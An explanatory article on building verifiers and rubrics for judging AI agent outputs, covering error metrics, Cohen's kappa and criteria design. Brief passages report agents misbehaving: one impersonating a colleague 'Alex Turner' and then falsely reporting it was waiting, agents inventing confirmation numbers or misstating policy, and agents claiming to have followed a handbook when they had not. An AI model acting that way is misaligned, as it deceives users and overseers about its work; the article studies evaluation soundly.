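# Building verifiers of AI agent outputs from human-written criteria, and checking that they work

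## What a verifier does and how its errors are counted

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over several steps, such as looking up a figure, running a calculation and entering the result in a form. A verifier is a system that examines the agent's output and returns a verdict on whether the agent succeeded. Developers use verifiers to score agents on benchmarks and to supply the reward signal when training new ones. Companies that run agents can also use verifiers to decide which outputs a person should inspect.

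For some tasks, a short program can decide whether an output is acceptable. For the many tasks where no such program exists, developers collect written descriptions of a good result, often from people who have done the task themselves, and have a language model compare each output with those descriptions.

### Steps, plans and the spread of errors

An agent step is one unit of work with its own instruction, input and output. *VeriLA* (Sung, Kim and Zhang, 2025), a framework for finding the failed steps in an agent system's work, uses a school word problem as an example. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she earn a day?

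A planning model divides the problem into four steps. Step 1, "identify operands", reads the numbers from the question. Step 2 subtracts the 3 breakfast eggs from 16, which leaves 13. Step 3 subtracts the 4 baking eggs, which leaves 9, and step 4 multiplies 9 by $2 to get $18. The plan is a graph with an edge from each step to every step that uses its output, so its edges are 1-2, 1-3, 1-4, 2-3 and 3-4. Step 3 needs the 13 eggs from step 2 and the number of baking eggs from step 1. Every later step uses step 1's output, so a number misread in step 1 can make all of them wrong.

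Suppose step 2 returns 12 instead of 13. Step 3 then correctly calculates 12 − 4 = 8, and step 4 correctly calculates 8 × $2 = $16. The final answer is wrong, although only step 2 contains a mistake. Checking only the final answer would detect the failure but not show which step caused it.

Whether steps 3 and 4 have also failed depends on the definition. Sung and colleagues check whether each arithmetic step had enough information to be done correctly, a requirement known as context sufficiency. In their illustration of the ducks problem, the first subtraction fails, so the two later steps lack the context they need and also count as failures. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, which grades agents that operate web browsers. It instead scores a run so that the agent does not lose points on everything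 that follows one early obstacle. Either rule can work, but the people who label the steps and the verifier that judges them have to follow the same one.

In a longer task, an early mistake can affect more of the later steps. The full record of an agent's actions and observations during a task is called its trajectory. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trajectory in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find a code repository. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

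Wang and colleagues also used a language model to trace where the failure began in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the 88 runs from their main collection, the first fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 74 of the 95 runs, the agents kept the faulty information and reused it. No human traced the same runs a second time to check the model's results. In 59% of the 88 runs, the model's choice was within one step of the step that earlier human labellers had called decisive, so the 18% is a rough estimate.

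### Right answers from wrong steps

An error that still leads to the right answer is harder to catch. Suppose step 1 of the ducks plan swaps two labels and records four eggs for breakfast and three for baking. Step 2 then wrongly gives 12 eggs left after breakfast. Step 3 subtracts three, and the answer is still $18. The plan would go wrong if another step needed the number of eggs left after breakfast.

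Teachers see pupils reach right answers by wrong reasoning. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), a study of AI tutors, gives the example (−8) − (−5). A pupil who reasons "8 minus 5 is 3, it's negative, so −3" gets it right without understanding double negatives, but the same rule fails on (−5) − (−8). Such cases cluster in questions where a common error still gives the right answer because of the particular numbers used, and two question types accounted for 71% of them.

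In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 worked solutions by three frontier models to difficult physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 contained a false step. Most of those errors mattered little, because the model later repaired them, they concerned a side remark, or the answer did not depend on them. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one, the model had to say whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. It correctly said that the frequency falls, but its reason was that the amplitude falls, and amplitude is a different quantity.

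Agents that act on other people's behalf have more ways to go wrong while reaching the right end state. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined customer-service agents on τ-bench, a benchmark that mainly scores whether the agent reached the correct end state. Depending on the model and the domain, 27% to 78% of the reported successes involved a violation along the way, such as misstating company policy or inventing a confirmation number. The definition of a violation is broad, since failing any one of six requirements counts, however minor. The researchers read all 131 flagged airline cases by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them.

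For this reason, Rosset and colleagues' verifier returns separate verdicts on process and outcome. An agent that finds the right product but is then stopped by a login page it has no password for gets full credit for process and fails on outcome.

### Program, judge or classifier

A program can settle the ducks problem by comparing the last output with 18, and can check step 2 by recomputing 16 − 3. Such checks are exact and repeatable, but they cover only what the programmer thought to include. In *FinVerBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial statements with deliberately inserted errors, a rule-based program tested 15 relationships between the figures. It flagged no error-free statements but missed 47% of the errors, because those errors broke relationships outside the 15. Programs can also crash, time out or return garbled output, so *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for automatically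 generated checking programs, includes "no valid decision" as an outcome alongside pass and fail, and gives no credit for it.

The second approach uses a judge, which is a language model prompted to decide whether an output meets a criterion. A criterion is a single written requirement that an output either meets or does not. Sung and colleagues check a subtraction step against three criteria: correct result, correct format, and sufficient context. A rubric is the set of criteria for one task or one kind of step, and some rubrics weight certain criteria more heavily.

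*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, connects the spread of rubrics to tasks that have no single known answer for a program to compare against. Many professional tasks are of this kind. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), a study of investment-banking tasks, experts wrote between 67 and 128 yes-or-no criteria for each task. Even a small errand can be impossible to check exactly. If a user asks for a restaurant table through one booking site and the agent books it through another, the result is a success for some users and a failure for others. Rosset and colleagues assume that the user mainly wants the table and is flexible about the site unless the request indicates otherwise. Somebody has to make that decision, and once it is written down, several people and a language model can all apply it.

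Separate criteria also give more information than one overall mark, because they identify which requirement the output missed. However, a judge's answer is less certain than a computed subtraction, because it is a prediction and can be wrong. The two approaches overlap. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) formally describes an exact match against a known answer as a rubric with a single criterion that a program can evaluate.

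The third approach is to train a classifier, a statistical model that learns from steps people have labelled as successes or failures and then predicts the labels of new steps. Its inputs can include a judge's answers to the criteria, as in VeriLA. "Verifier" means the whole system that turns an output into a verdict, whether it contains a program, a judge, a classifier or some mixture.

### Counting the errors

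Testing a verifier requires outputs with gold labels. A gold label is the human verdict, or an independently known result, that developers train or test the verifier against. Comparing the verifier's verdicts with the gold labels gives four counts. The following figures are invented to show a common pattern.

| | Correct steps | Failed steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier passes the step | 77 | 8 (false passes) | 85 |
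| Verifier flags the step | 3 (false alarms) | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

A false pass is a failed output that the verifier accepts. A false alarm is a correct output that it rejects.

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the gold label, here (77 + 12) / 100 = 89%. The verifier passes 8 of the 20 failed steps (40%) and raises a false alarm on only 3 of the 80 correct steps (about 4%). Its accuracy is high despite the missed failures because there are four times as many correct steps as failed ones. A verifier that passed every step would be 80% accurate. Similarly, in the banking study the agents met 66.3% of the criteria, so a verifier that always answered "met" would be right about two-thirds of the time.

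Precision is the share of flagged steps that really failed, 12 / 15 = 80%. Recall is the share of failed steps that the verifier flagged, 12 / 20 = 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.80 × 0.60 / (0.80 + 0.60) = 0.69, and it is high only when both are high.

A verifier can get high recall just by flagging almost everything. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to find errors in the physics solutions, and one model flagged 94.5% of all the solutions. It caught 97% of the flawed ones, the highest recall of the eight, but cleared only 8% of the sound ones.

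Balanced accuracy guards against this by averaging the recall on each class. The verifier in the table flags 60% of failed steps and passes 77 / 80 = 96% of correct ones, so its balanced accuracy is 78%. A verifier that passes everything, or flags everything, scores 50%. The indiscriminate physics checker scored 52.5%. *VerifierBench* rescales the measure so that a constant verdict scores 0 and a perfect verifier scores 100. On that scale, the verifier in the table would score 56.

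*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues that this should be the main measure for choosing a judge, because judges are often used to compare how often two systems fail. If a share *x* of a system's steps fail, the verifier flags a share equal to recall × *x* + false alarm rate × (1 − *x*). The measured difference between two systems is therefore the true difference multiplied by (recall − false alarm rate), which is the rescaled balanced accuracy. With the verifier in the table, an agent that fails 20% of its steps and another that fails 10% would appear to fail 15% and 9.4%, a gap of less than six points instead of ten.

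They also compare two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which violated a policy. Judge A missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms. Judge B missed 36 and raised 69. B has higher accuracy and F1, but A has higher balanced accuracy, which makes A the better choice for comparing systems. A team that pays a person to check every flag might reasonably prefer B, because balanced accuracy doesn't account for how much each kind of error matters to the team.

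### Agreement beyond chance

Many papers report Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two raters agree beyond what is expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e). Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck alone, given how often each rater uses each label. In the table, p_o is 0.89. The gold labels mark 80% of steps as correct and the verifier passes 85%, so by chance they would agree on "correct" for 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of steps and on "failed" for 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%. That makes p_e 0.71, and κ = (0.89 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.62.

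The correction for chance can be large. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two chatbot answers. The judge with the highest kappa, 0.51, agreed with human raters 84.9% of the time. Chance does not explain all of that gap, because 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70 if the two labels were used equally often. The agreement figure excludes comparisons that humans called ties, and the kappa figure apparently includes them.

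Kappa can fall when one class is rare, even if the verifier's error rates stay the same. If the verifier from the table checks 800 correct steps and 20 failed ones at the same error rates, it raises 30 false alarms and still catches 12 failures. Accuracy rises to 95% and balanced accuracy stays at 78%, but precision on failures drops from 80% to 29% and kappa falls from 0.62 to 0.37. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, several judges had kappas near or below zero on rare violations despite high raw agreement with the human annotators. Kappas from datasets with different failure rates are therefore a poor basis for ranking verifiers.

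Kappa also does not show whether a verifier's errors are mostly passed failures or rejected successes. On 140 web-browsing trajectories, the Universal Verifier reached a kappa of 0.64 for outcomes, close to the 0.62 in the table. But it passed 1% of the failures and rejected 32% of the successes, nearly the reverse of the invented verifier's error rates.

### Which class is "positive"

Precision, recall and F1 depend on which class is called "positive", and papers choose differently. *FinVerBench* and Yeadon and colleagues count an error as positive. *BankerToolBench* (2026), the source of the banking study's tasks, counts a criterion that the output met as positive, and Rosset and colleagues count success as positive. The same 100 steps give very different figures under the two conventions.

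| Measure | Positive = failed step | Positive = correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 12/15 = 80% | 77/85 = 91% |
| Recall | 12/20 = 60% | 77/80 = 96% |
| F1 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| "False positive rate" | 3/80 = 4% | 8/20 = 40% |
| Balanced accuracy | 78% | 78% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.62 |

"False positive rate" is the term most likely to mislead, because papers use it for opposite errors. *FinVerBench* uses it for the share of clean statements that the program flagged, which is a false alarm rate. Rosset and colleagues use it for the share of failed trajectories that the verifier accepted, which is a false pass rate. The terms "false pass rate" and "false alarm rate" avoid this ambiguity, because the first is always a share of the failed outputs and the second is always a share of the correct ones.

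## Collecting criteria from people who have done the task

Every gold label depends on someone's idea of a good result. People who know the task have to write that idea down as criteria before anyone can label steps or prompt a judge.

### From sample solutions to criteria

Sung and colleagues first had a language model solve sample problems step by step. They gave 50 of these solutions to AI practitioners, who looked for the most common kinds of step. In the sample solution to the ducks problem, the model adds 3 and 4 to get the 7 eggs Janet uses, subtracts 7 from 16, and multiplies the remaining 9 by $2. A practitioner would note addition, subtraction and multiplication as kinds of step.

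The practitioners then defined an agent for each common kind of step, giving each a role, an input and an output format. Their list has nine agents: identify operands, add, subtract, multiply, divide, filter, sort, convert format and date lookup. Finally, users wrote criteria for each agent, based on their experience of doing the task with this list. Here are three of the nine.

| | Identify operands | Add | Filter |
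|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A maths question | A list of operands | A list and a condition |
| Output | Names with their values | One number or date | A shorter list |
| Accuracy | Are numerical values accurate? | Is the sum correct? | – |
| Relevance | Are all operands relevant? | – | Are irrelevant items excluded? |
| Coverage or completeness | Are all necessary operands identified? | – | Are all valid items included? |
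| Clarity | Are operand descriptions clear? | – | – |
| Format adherence | Is the output correctly formatted? | Same | Same |
| Context sufficiency | – | Is the context enough to solve the task? | Same |

The criteria differ because the steps fail in different ways. "Identify operands", which picks numbers out of a question, can miss one or include one that the calculation doesn't need. An addition step gets its numbers from elsewhere, so it needs a criterion about whether it received enough information. "Identify operands" has no such criterion, presumably because it reads the original question.

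The nine agents have 31 criteria in total, and each set applies to every step of its kind. One dataset of school word problems produced 1,975 steps, so a team using this approach can spend time on the wording of each criterion.

Sung and colleagues don't say how many practitioners or users took part, or whether these were the same people. They also don't say how the users settled disagreements, or whether anyone revised the criteria after reading the agents' outputs. A team copying the procedure would want to know these details. They may not matter much for an addition step, since most people would write similar criteria for it, but they matter more when people have different ideas of a good result or haven't fully worked out their own.

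### How grading changes the criteria

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine industry practitioners write criteria with a tool called EvalGen. The main task was to check how well a language model had extracted named entities, such as people and companies, from 100 tweets. EvalGen suggests criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to. The user then grades outputs as good or bad, and the tool looks for automatic checks that agree with those grades.

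The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading led them to change those criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants started with the rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to accept an output if most of its entities were proper nouns.

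Reading outputs also exposed disagreements that the wording of the criteria had hidden. All the participants had a criterion against hashtags in the output. One meant that the model should not extract Nike at all from a tweet containing "#Nike", while another wanted it to extract Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both participants the same check for the hashtag character, which suited only the second. Two VeriLA users could also agree on the wording of a criterion but apply it differently.

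Drift also makes early grades unreliable. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades. Several others went back and changed their grades.

These observations suggest an order of work:

1. Draft the criteria from the task and from experience of doing it.
2. Grade a sample of real outputs, noting the reason for each rejection.
3. Revise the criteria, then regrade the whole sample under the new version.
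4. Freeze the criteria before collecting the labels that will train or test the verifier.

Without the third step, the sample would contain grades based on two definitions of success. The fourth step prevents the same problem in the much larger set of gold labels and stops developers from adjusting the criteria to suit the verifier's results. The final test should also exclude the outputs used for revision, because the criteria have already been fitted to them.

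Nobody has established how large the sample should be. One participant who had started with the criteria thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. It's also unclear whether people's criteria ever stop changing. The sessions lasted about an hour, and Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, because people were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw. Freezing the criteria is therefore a practical decision, and a team should expect to revisit them when it changes the agent or its underlying model.

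### Experts, users and models as authors

A first draft is still worth writing, even though people need to see outputs anyway. The best evidence for this comes from an interview study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026). It compared criteria from ten experts (five dietitians and five maths teachers), ten lay users who had previously received help from a dietitian or a tutor, and five language models.

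Each person read three requests in their field, such as one for breakfast advice or a hint on an algebra problem. They spent about 10 minutes per request writing criteria from the request alone. They then read three model-written answers and spent about 15 minutes revising or adding criteria. The five models went through the same two stages.

| Request | Expert | Lay user | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
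| Breakfast advice | Cereals under 20% of the daily value for added sugar, and at least 10% for fibre and for protein | List every ingredient and the nutrition facts | Assess the added sugar in the cereal and its possible impact |
| Hint on an equation | Offer another approach, such as order of operations | Go through the solution from the start and show where the student is | Guide the student without solving the whole problem |
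| Explain quadratics | Include the standard form, ax² + bx + c | Begin with a short introduction | State the quadratic formula correctly |

The experts added facts and professional standards that were not in the request. Lay users wrote more about layout, plain language and what they could do with the answer. The models mostly restated the request in general terms.

The experts wrote much of their specialist content before they saw any answers, and focused more on presentation afterwards. The dietitians' criteria about whether an answer was understandable rose from none to an average of 4.2, while their criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. All three groups also began to write criteria about things the answers already contained, such as bullet points or an encouraging tone. An expert who starts from the outputs may therefore never write down a requirement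 that every output misses.

Seeing the answers still helped the people writing criteria. When an answer recommended unsuitable diets, one dietitian added a criterion naming the diets to exclude. Another wanted answers to call sugar content above 20% of the daily value "high" instead of "likely high". The models rarely wrote criteria that corrected an answer and tended to require features it already had. After reading answers to the algebra request, one model wrote a criterion requiring a breakdown of the next steps, while a teacher wanted the answer to stop after the first step so the student could try it.

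Rosset and colleagues had a related problem with the Universal Verifier, which has a model write a new rubric for each web task. In early versions, a single model call both wrote and scored the rubric, so the model had access to the agent's work and produced lenient criteria that the agent had already met. They fixed this by having the model write the rubric from the task alone.

Szymanski and colleagues studied the criteria people wrote but did not test whether the experts' criteria led to more accurate verdicts. The models were from 2024 or earlier and had minimal instructions, so newer models with better prompts might write less generic criteria.

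### Measuring the gap between human and model criteria

A direct test is to compare the same judge's accuracy with a human-written rubric and with a model-written one. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,147 pairs of responses to requests in areas such as coding, science and general chat. For each pair, the judge had to pick the response that humans preferred.

Ordinary judges without a rubric scored roughly 40% to 47%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Judges that wrote their own rubric first reached about 58%. Human-written rubrics raised accuracy by about another 27 points. Since the judge and its settings stayed the same, the difference came from the criteria. Generating more model-written criteria helped little.

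Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to requirements that people infer from the purpose of a request. A walking tour for elderly visitors needs rest breaks and accessible routes, even if the request mentions neither. Models checked explicit instructions well but often missed requirements like these.

The gap is probably smaller than 27 points on everyday work. The benchmark deliberately includes hard cases, such as pairs where the worse response is longer or better formatted, which also explains the scores below chance. The human rubrics also received more work than the model's, which were unreviewed drafts. Two annotators independently wrote each human rubric, and a senior reviewer merged their versions, keeping only what they agreed on.

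*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) measured how closely model-written criteria matched those that physicians had written for health questions. An off-the-shelf 14-billion-parameter model matched them poorly, but did better when it was first given human-written rubrics for similar questions. A poor match doesn't prove that a criterion is bad, because two sensible authors can choose different requirements. Still, showing a model good examples is an easy way to improve its draft.

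Dhole and Agichtein also compared criteria written for each question with five general criteria, such as accuracy and completeness. Judges were better at telling good answers from bad ones with the question-specific criteria. The good and bad answers often both met the general criteria, which produced ties. A model had deliberately written the bad answers to satisfy criteria from unrelated questions, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to subtler errors.

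Reusable criteria like those in VeriLA are potentially weak because they leave out the specifics of each task. They work for arithmetic because the inputs to each step supply those specifics. Nothing equivalent supplies the detail for a criterion such as "is the advice accurate?", so many professional tasks need their own rubrics. Having people write all of these rubrics is expensive, which is the main argument for using models instead.

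*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds and reads the relevant code files before writing criteria for a software repair. The criteria cover the size of the change, the requirements in the bug report, the integrity of the code and its behaviour when it runs. A separate judge scores each proposed repair against the criteria without running the code.

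In a test on 500 real software problems, a coding model produced 16 repairs for each problem and the verifier picked one. Picking at random solved 22.6% of the problems, and a perfect picker would have solved 51.4%. Picking with the rubrics solved 40.6%, compared with 37.1% for a judge that rated each repair directly. Writing a rubric cost about 25 cents per problem, or roughly $120 in total.

Access to the code made the criteria more precise. Without it, the model wrote that a repair should modify "the kbd role implementation file that contains HTML generation logic", but after exploring the code, it named the KeyboardTransform class in transforms.py. Removing access lowered the success rate by 4.0 points, which eliminated the advantage over the direct judge. With a second coding model, the drop was only 1.4 points.

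These results show that model-written criteria can be useful when the model can look up the missing facts. Raghavendra and colleagues did not include human-written rubrics in the comparison, so we can't conclude that model-written criteria match human ones. An agent can find a class name in a repository, but it may have no way to look up a dietitian's reason for avoiding a term or a teacher's reason for stopping after one step.

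It makes sense for a model to draft the criteria and for someone who has done the task to correct them. Eight of the nine EvalGen participants were pleased with the suggested criteria, and they typically deleted some and added one or two of their own. Given the results on seeing outputs first, the expert should probably make a few notes before reading the model's draft, although none of these studies tested this.

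### Defects and repairs

Certain mistakes recur when writing criteria. Rosset and colleagues estimate informally that better rubric design alone produced about half of their verifier's improvement in kappa. Most of their examples of these mistakes come from model-written rubrics, but people can make them too.

Unstated requirements are the easiest to spot. One task asked an agent to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and songs by the performers on Spotify. The original rubric also gave points for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent scored 5 of 9 and failed. Without those three criteria, it scored 5 of 6 and passed. The fix was to tell the rubric writer to grade only what the task requires.

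Applying that rule too literally would also remove the rest breaks from the walking tour. A better test is whether the person who made the request would consider the result unfinished or unusable without the item. Elderly visitors may be unable to complete a tour without rest breaks, but a list of songs is still usable without links.

Overlapping criteria can deduct points twice for one error. Rosset and colleagues describe a task that asked for the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest surname. The agent chose Timberlake when the answer was Kirkpatrick, then correctly looked up Timberlake's net worth. If one criterion asks for the right member and a second asks for Kirkpatrick's net worth, the agent loses points on both for a single miscount. They fixed this by having the second criterion ask for the net worth of the member the agent had identified.

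VeriLA's criteria have a similar ambiguity. In the ducks problem, the first subtraction wrongly returns 12, and the next step receives that 12 and returns 8. "Is the result correct?" could mean correct for the problem or correct for the numbers the step received. If it means correct for the problem, the step fails on both accuracy and context sufficiency because of the same earlier mistake. If the question were "Does the output equal the first number received minus the second?", the step would fail only on context sufficiency.

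Some criteria apply only under certain conditions. For example, a user asked what a window seat would cost on direct AirAsia flights between Singapore and Langkawi, and wanted to be told if no flights were available. The rubric gave 2 points for running the search, 7 for finding out whether there were direct flights, and 4 for reporting the seat price. If there were no flights, an agent that correctly reported this would get only 9 of 13 points, or 69%, because it had no price to report. Rosset and colleagues attach the condition to the criterion and, when the condition is not met, leave its points out of both the score and the total, so the agent gets 9 out of 9.

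A compound criterion combines several requirements under a single answer. The dietitian's cereal criterion, for example, sets thresholds for sugar, fibre and protein. If a cereal meets only two of them, a yes-or-no judge has to answer no, and the developer can't see which threshold the cereal missed. Zhang and colleagues required annotators to put exactly one constraint in each item, which would split this criterion into three.

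Splitting a criterion also changes its weight. If the cereal criterion is one of three equally weighted items, it accounts for a third of the score, but splitting it into three makes it three of five items, or 60% of the score. A team that averages its criteria should give each new item a third of the original criterion's weight, unless it wants nutrition to count for more.

A criterion may also leave out a fact the judge needs. In the quadratics example, the model's criterion required the answer to state the formula correctly, which left the judge to recall the formula. The teacher wrote out the standard form the answer should contain. For a reusable criterion, the author can point to the source of the fact, as in "the first number received". For a one-off task, the author can put the expected figure in the criterion, along with any acceptable rounding. That figure may be wrong, so somebody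 has to check it.

### Grading an expert's own solution

One way to find such errors is to grade a solution that ought to pass. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. For each task, experts wrote one to ten criteria covering only what was needed to complete it. They also produced their own answer, called a gold output, and graded it by hand against the criteria.

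If the expert's answer fails a criterion, either the answer or the criterion is wrong. The criterion may require something that wasn't part of the task, contradict another criterion or contain the wrong figure. However, an expert who misunderstood the task could make the same mistake in both the answer and the rubric. Vidgen and colleagues therefore had other experts do 96 of the tasks from scratch. This revealed a minor problem with the prompt, the rubric or the task's descriptive data in 10% of them, even though the tasks had already been reviewed several times. The team then applied the fixes across the rest of the benchmark.

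The same check is useful for model-written criteria. Raghavendra and colleagues scored the repairs that human developers had made, all of which passed the benchmark's tests. These repairs received an average of only 82% of the available points under the rubrics from the paper's main model. Many of the lost points came from criteria that were too specific about where or how widely to edit the code.

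Testing the criteria on a good solution can't show that they are too lenient, because a good solution would pass lenient criteria too. The team also needs outputs with known faults, each of which should fail at least one criterion. It can use the outputs that people already rejected while grading the first sample.

### Rewriting a vague criterion

The vaguest question in the VeriLA table is "Are operand descriptions clear?" The following two invented outputs for step 1 of the ducks problem can help make it testable.

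| | Names and values |
|---|---|
| Output A | eggs laid per day: 16; eggs eaten for breakfast: 3; eggs used for baking: 4; price per egg: 2 |
| Output B | total: 16; eggs: 3; eggs: 4; price: 2 |

Most people would call A clear and B unclear, but they might disagree about a name like "breakfast". What matters is whether the later steps can use the names to pick out the right numbers. A first draft based on that purpose might contain three questions:

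1. Does every number have a different name?
2. Does each name fit exactly one quantity in the question?
3. Does each name include the unit or period, such as "per day"?

Output A fails the third question, because "eggs eaten for breakfast" does not include "per day". Nobody needs those words here, since every quantity of eggs in the problem is daily, so the question is too strict. The price is different, because step 4 has to know that $2 buys one egg and not a dozen. Output B reveals an overlap: its repeated name "eggs" fails both the first and second questions. The second already covers repeated names, so the first can go. Two criteria remain:

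1. Does each name fit exactly one quantity in the question?
2. If a number is a price, does its name state what that price buys? (Skip this if there are no prices.)

Output A now passes both, and output B fails both for separate reasons. The name "breakfast" passes too, because the question gives only one quantity for breakfast.

A third output could have the same names as A but swap the breakfast and baking numbers. Its names are clear, so it should pass these two criteria and fail on accuracy. But a judge asked "Are numerical values accurate?" might pass it, since both numbers appear in the question. The accuracy criterion therefore also needs to be rewritten, as "Does each name have the value that the question gives for that quantity?"

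## Turning criteria into program checks and evaluator prompts

A team with a finished list of criteria has to decide which ones to check with code and which to give to a judge, either a person or a language model. One line of code can check whether a subtraction step's output equals the first number it received minus the second, but a judge is needed to check whether each name in step 1 fits exactly one quantity in the question.

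### Sorting the criteria

In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this decision for 77 everyday tasks, such as choosing products and planning trips. For each task, at least three people agreed on the criteria, 7.6 on average, and sorted them by what a checker would need to know. In one task, the agent has to recommend one to three studio flats to rent.

| What the criterion depends on | Who or what checks it | Example from the rental task |
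|---|---|---|
| Only what the agent submitted | A program | The monthly cost adds up and is within the user's limit |
| A fact on a web page | A model that compares the claim with the page the agent cited | The listing shows the stated rent and availability date |
| A judgement of quality | A judge that rates it from 1 to 5 | The recommendation is useful to the person renting |

If a cited page won't load, the claim counts as unverified, not false. The judge receives the results of the other checks before it gives its rating.

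Huang and colleagues tested this arrangement by scoring 50 saved agent runs five times each. With all three kinds of check, repeated scores for the same run had an average standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a judge that had the task's rubric but no separate checks and 4.5 for a judge with one general prompt for every task. They also planted errors in the runs, such as a changed price or a slightly altered name. The full system caught 91% of these errors, while the two simpler judges missed more of the subtle ones.

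Programs can check much more than arithmetic if they have access to the systems the agent worked in. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 65 office tasks, each governed by a long company handbook. It uses no judge and instead pairs each of its 824 criteria with a Python function called `verify`, which inspects the files, mailbox, calendar and other services after the agent has finished. Of the criteria, 592 cover things the agent had to do and 232 cover things it must not have done.

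In one task, the agent had to add three exit interviews to a calendar that already had 283 events. Three functions check that the interviews are at the right times, and another checks that the calendar has exactly 286 events, so an agent that also schedules a fourth interview fails. A judge reading the agent's final report could easily miss the extra meeting, because agents in this benchmark often reported that they had followed the handbook when they hadn't.

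The count would not catch an agent that deleted an old meeting and added an unnecessary one, because it would also end up with 286 events. Comparing the original events with a saved copy would catch this. Programs can also be too strict, so Panavas and colleagues made theirs accept harmless variations such as different date formats. They also ran models on each task repeatedly and revised any criterion that a solution based on a correct reading of the handbook could not satisfy, or that a plainly wrong solution could pass.

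Sung and colleagues used a judge to check all of VeriLA's criteria, including the ones about sums. In the ducks problem, a program could do some of this checking.

| Criterion | What a program can check | What is left for a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 2 to 4: correct result | Recompute it from the numbers received | Nothing |
| Steps 2 to 4: correct format | The output is a single number | Nothing |
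| Steps 2 to 4: sufficient context | Two numbers arrived | They are the right two quantities |
| Step 1: accurate values | Every name has a number | Each number belongs to that name in the question |

The program would catch a missing number, but the judge would have to catch a swap between the breakfast and baking eggs.

### Building the evaluator prompt

VeriLA's prompt is a template that a program fills in for each step. For step 2 of the ducks problem, the filled-in parts would look roughly like this.

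| Part | Content for step 2 |
|---|---|
| Role | An assistant that evaluates the "subtract" agent's answer on several criteria |
| Instruction the agent received | Subtract the breakfast eggs from the eggs laid per day |
| Context | Eggs laid per day: 16; eggs eaten for breakfast: 3 |
| Expected input | A list of numbers or dates |
| Expected output | One number or date |
| The agent's answer | 13 |
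| Examples | Other subtraction answers with their scores |
| Criteria | Correct result, correct format, sufficient context |
| Answer format | A score between 0 and 1 for each criterion, in a layout a program can read |

A prompt can be much shorter when each criterion contains everything the judge needs. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a method for generating rubrics, gives the judge only the response and one criterion, without the original task, and has it answer YES or NO. This would work for "The answer gives the standard form of a quadratic, ax² + bx + c", but not for "Does the output equal the first number received minus the second?", because the prompt wouldn't include the numbers the agent received. Reusable criteria therefore need the longer prompt.

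Two instructions in VeriLA's template could cause errors. First, the judge must ignore a context of "None" and rely on its own knowledge. This makes sense for "identify operands", which needs no earlier output, but in a subtraction step the context sufficiency criterion should detect that context is missing. Second, the judge must pick the relevant criteria from a list. The kind of agent that produced the answer is already known, so a program can insert the right criteria and remove one opportunity for error.

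The examples seem to help a little. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested them on students' chemistry answers in *Autorubric*, which presents an open-source toolkit for rubric-based judging. They balanced the examples between met and unmet criteria so that the judge would not learn to expect one answer. The judge agreed with the human grader on 78.0% of 819 verdicts without examples and 80.7% with five. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 others wrong.

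Removing the examples lowered accuracy on a set of chatbot conversations by 0.6 and 2.7 points for two models and raised it by 2.1 points for a third. Each version was run once, so differences this small may be due to chance. A team can take examples from the outputs it graded while revising the criteria, since the final test already excludes those outputs.

### Yes or no, or a score between 0 and 1

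VeriLA's template lets the judge give each criterion any score from 0 to 1, but the paper's example uses only 0 and 1, and Sung and colleagues describe the scores as binary. In the example, an addition agent answers "9 apples", and the judge gives it 1 for accuracy, 0 for sufficient context and 1 for format. The format score is debatable, since the agent was supposed to return a plain number or a date.

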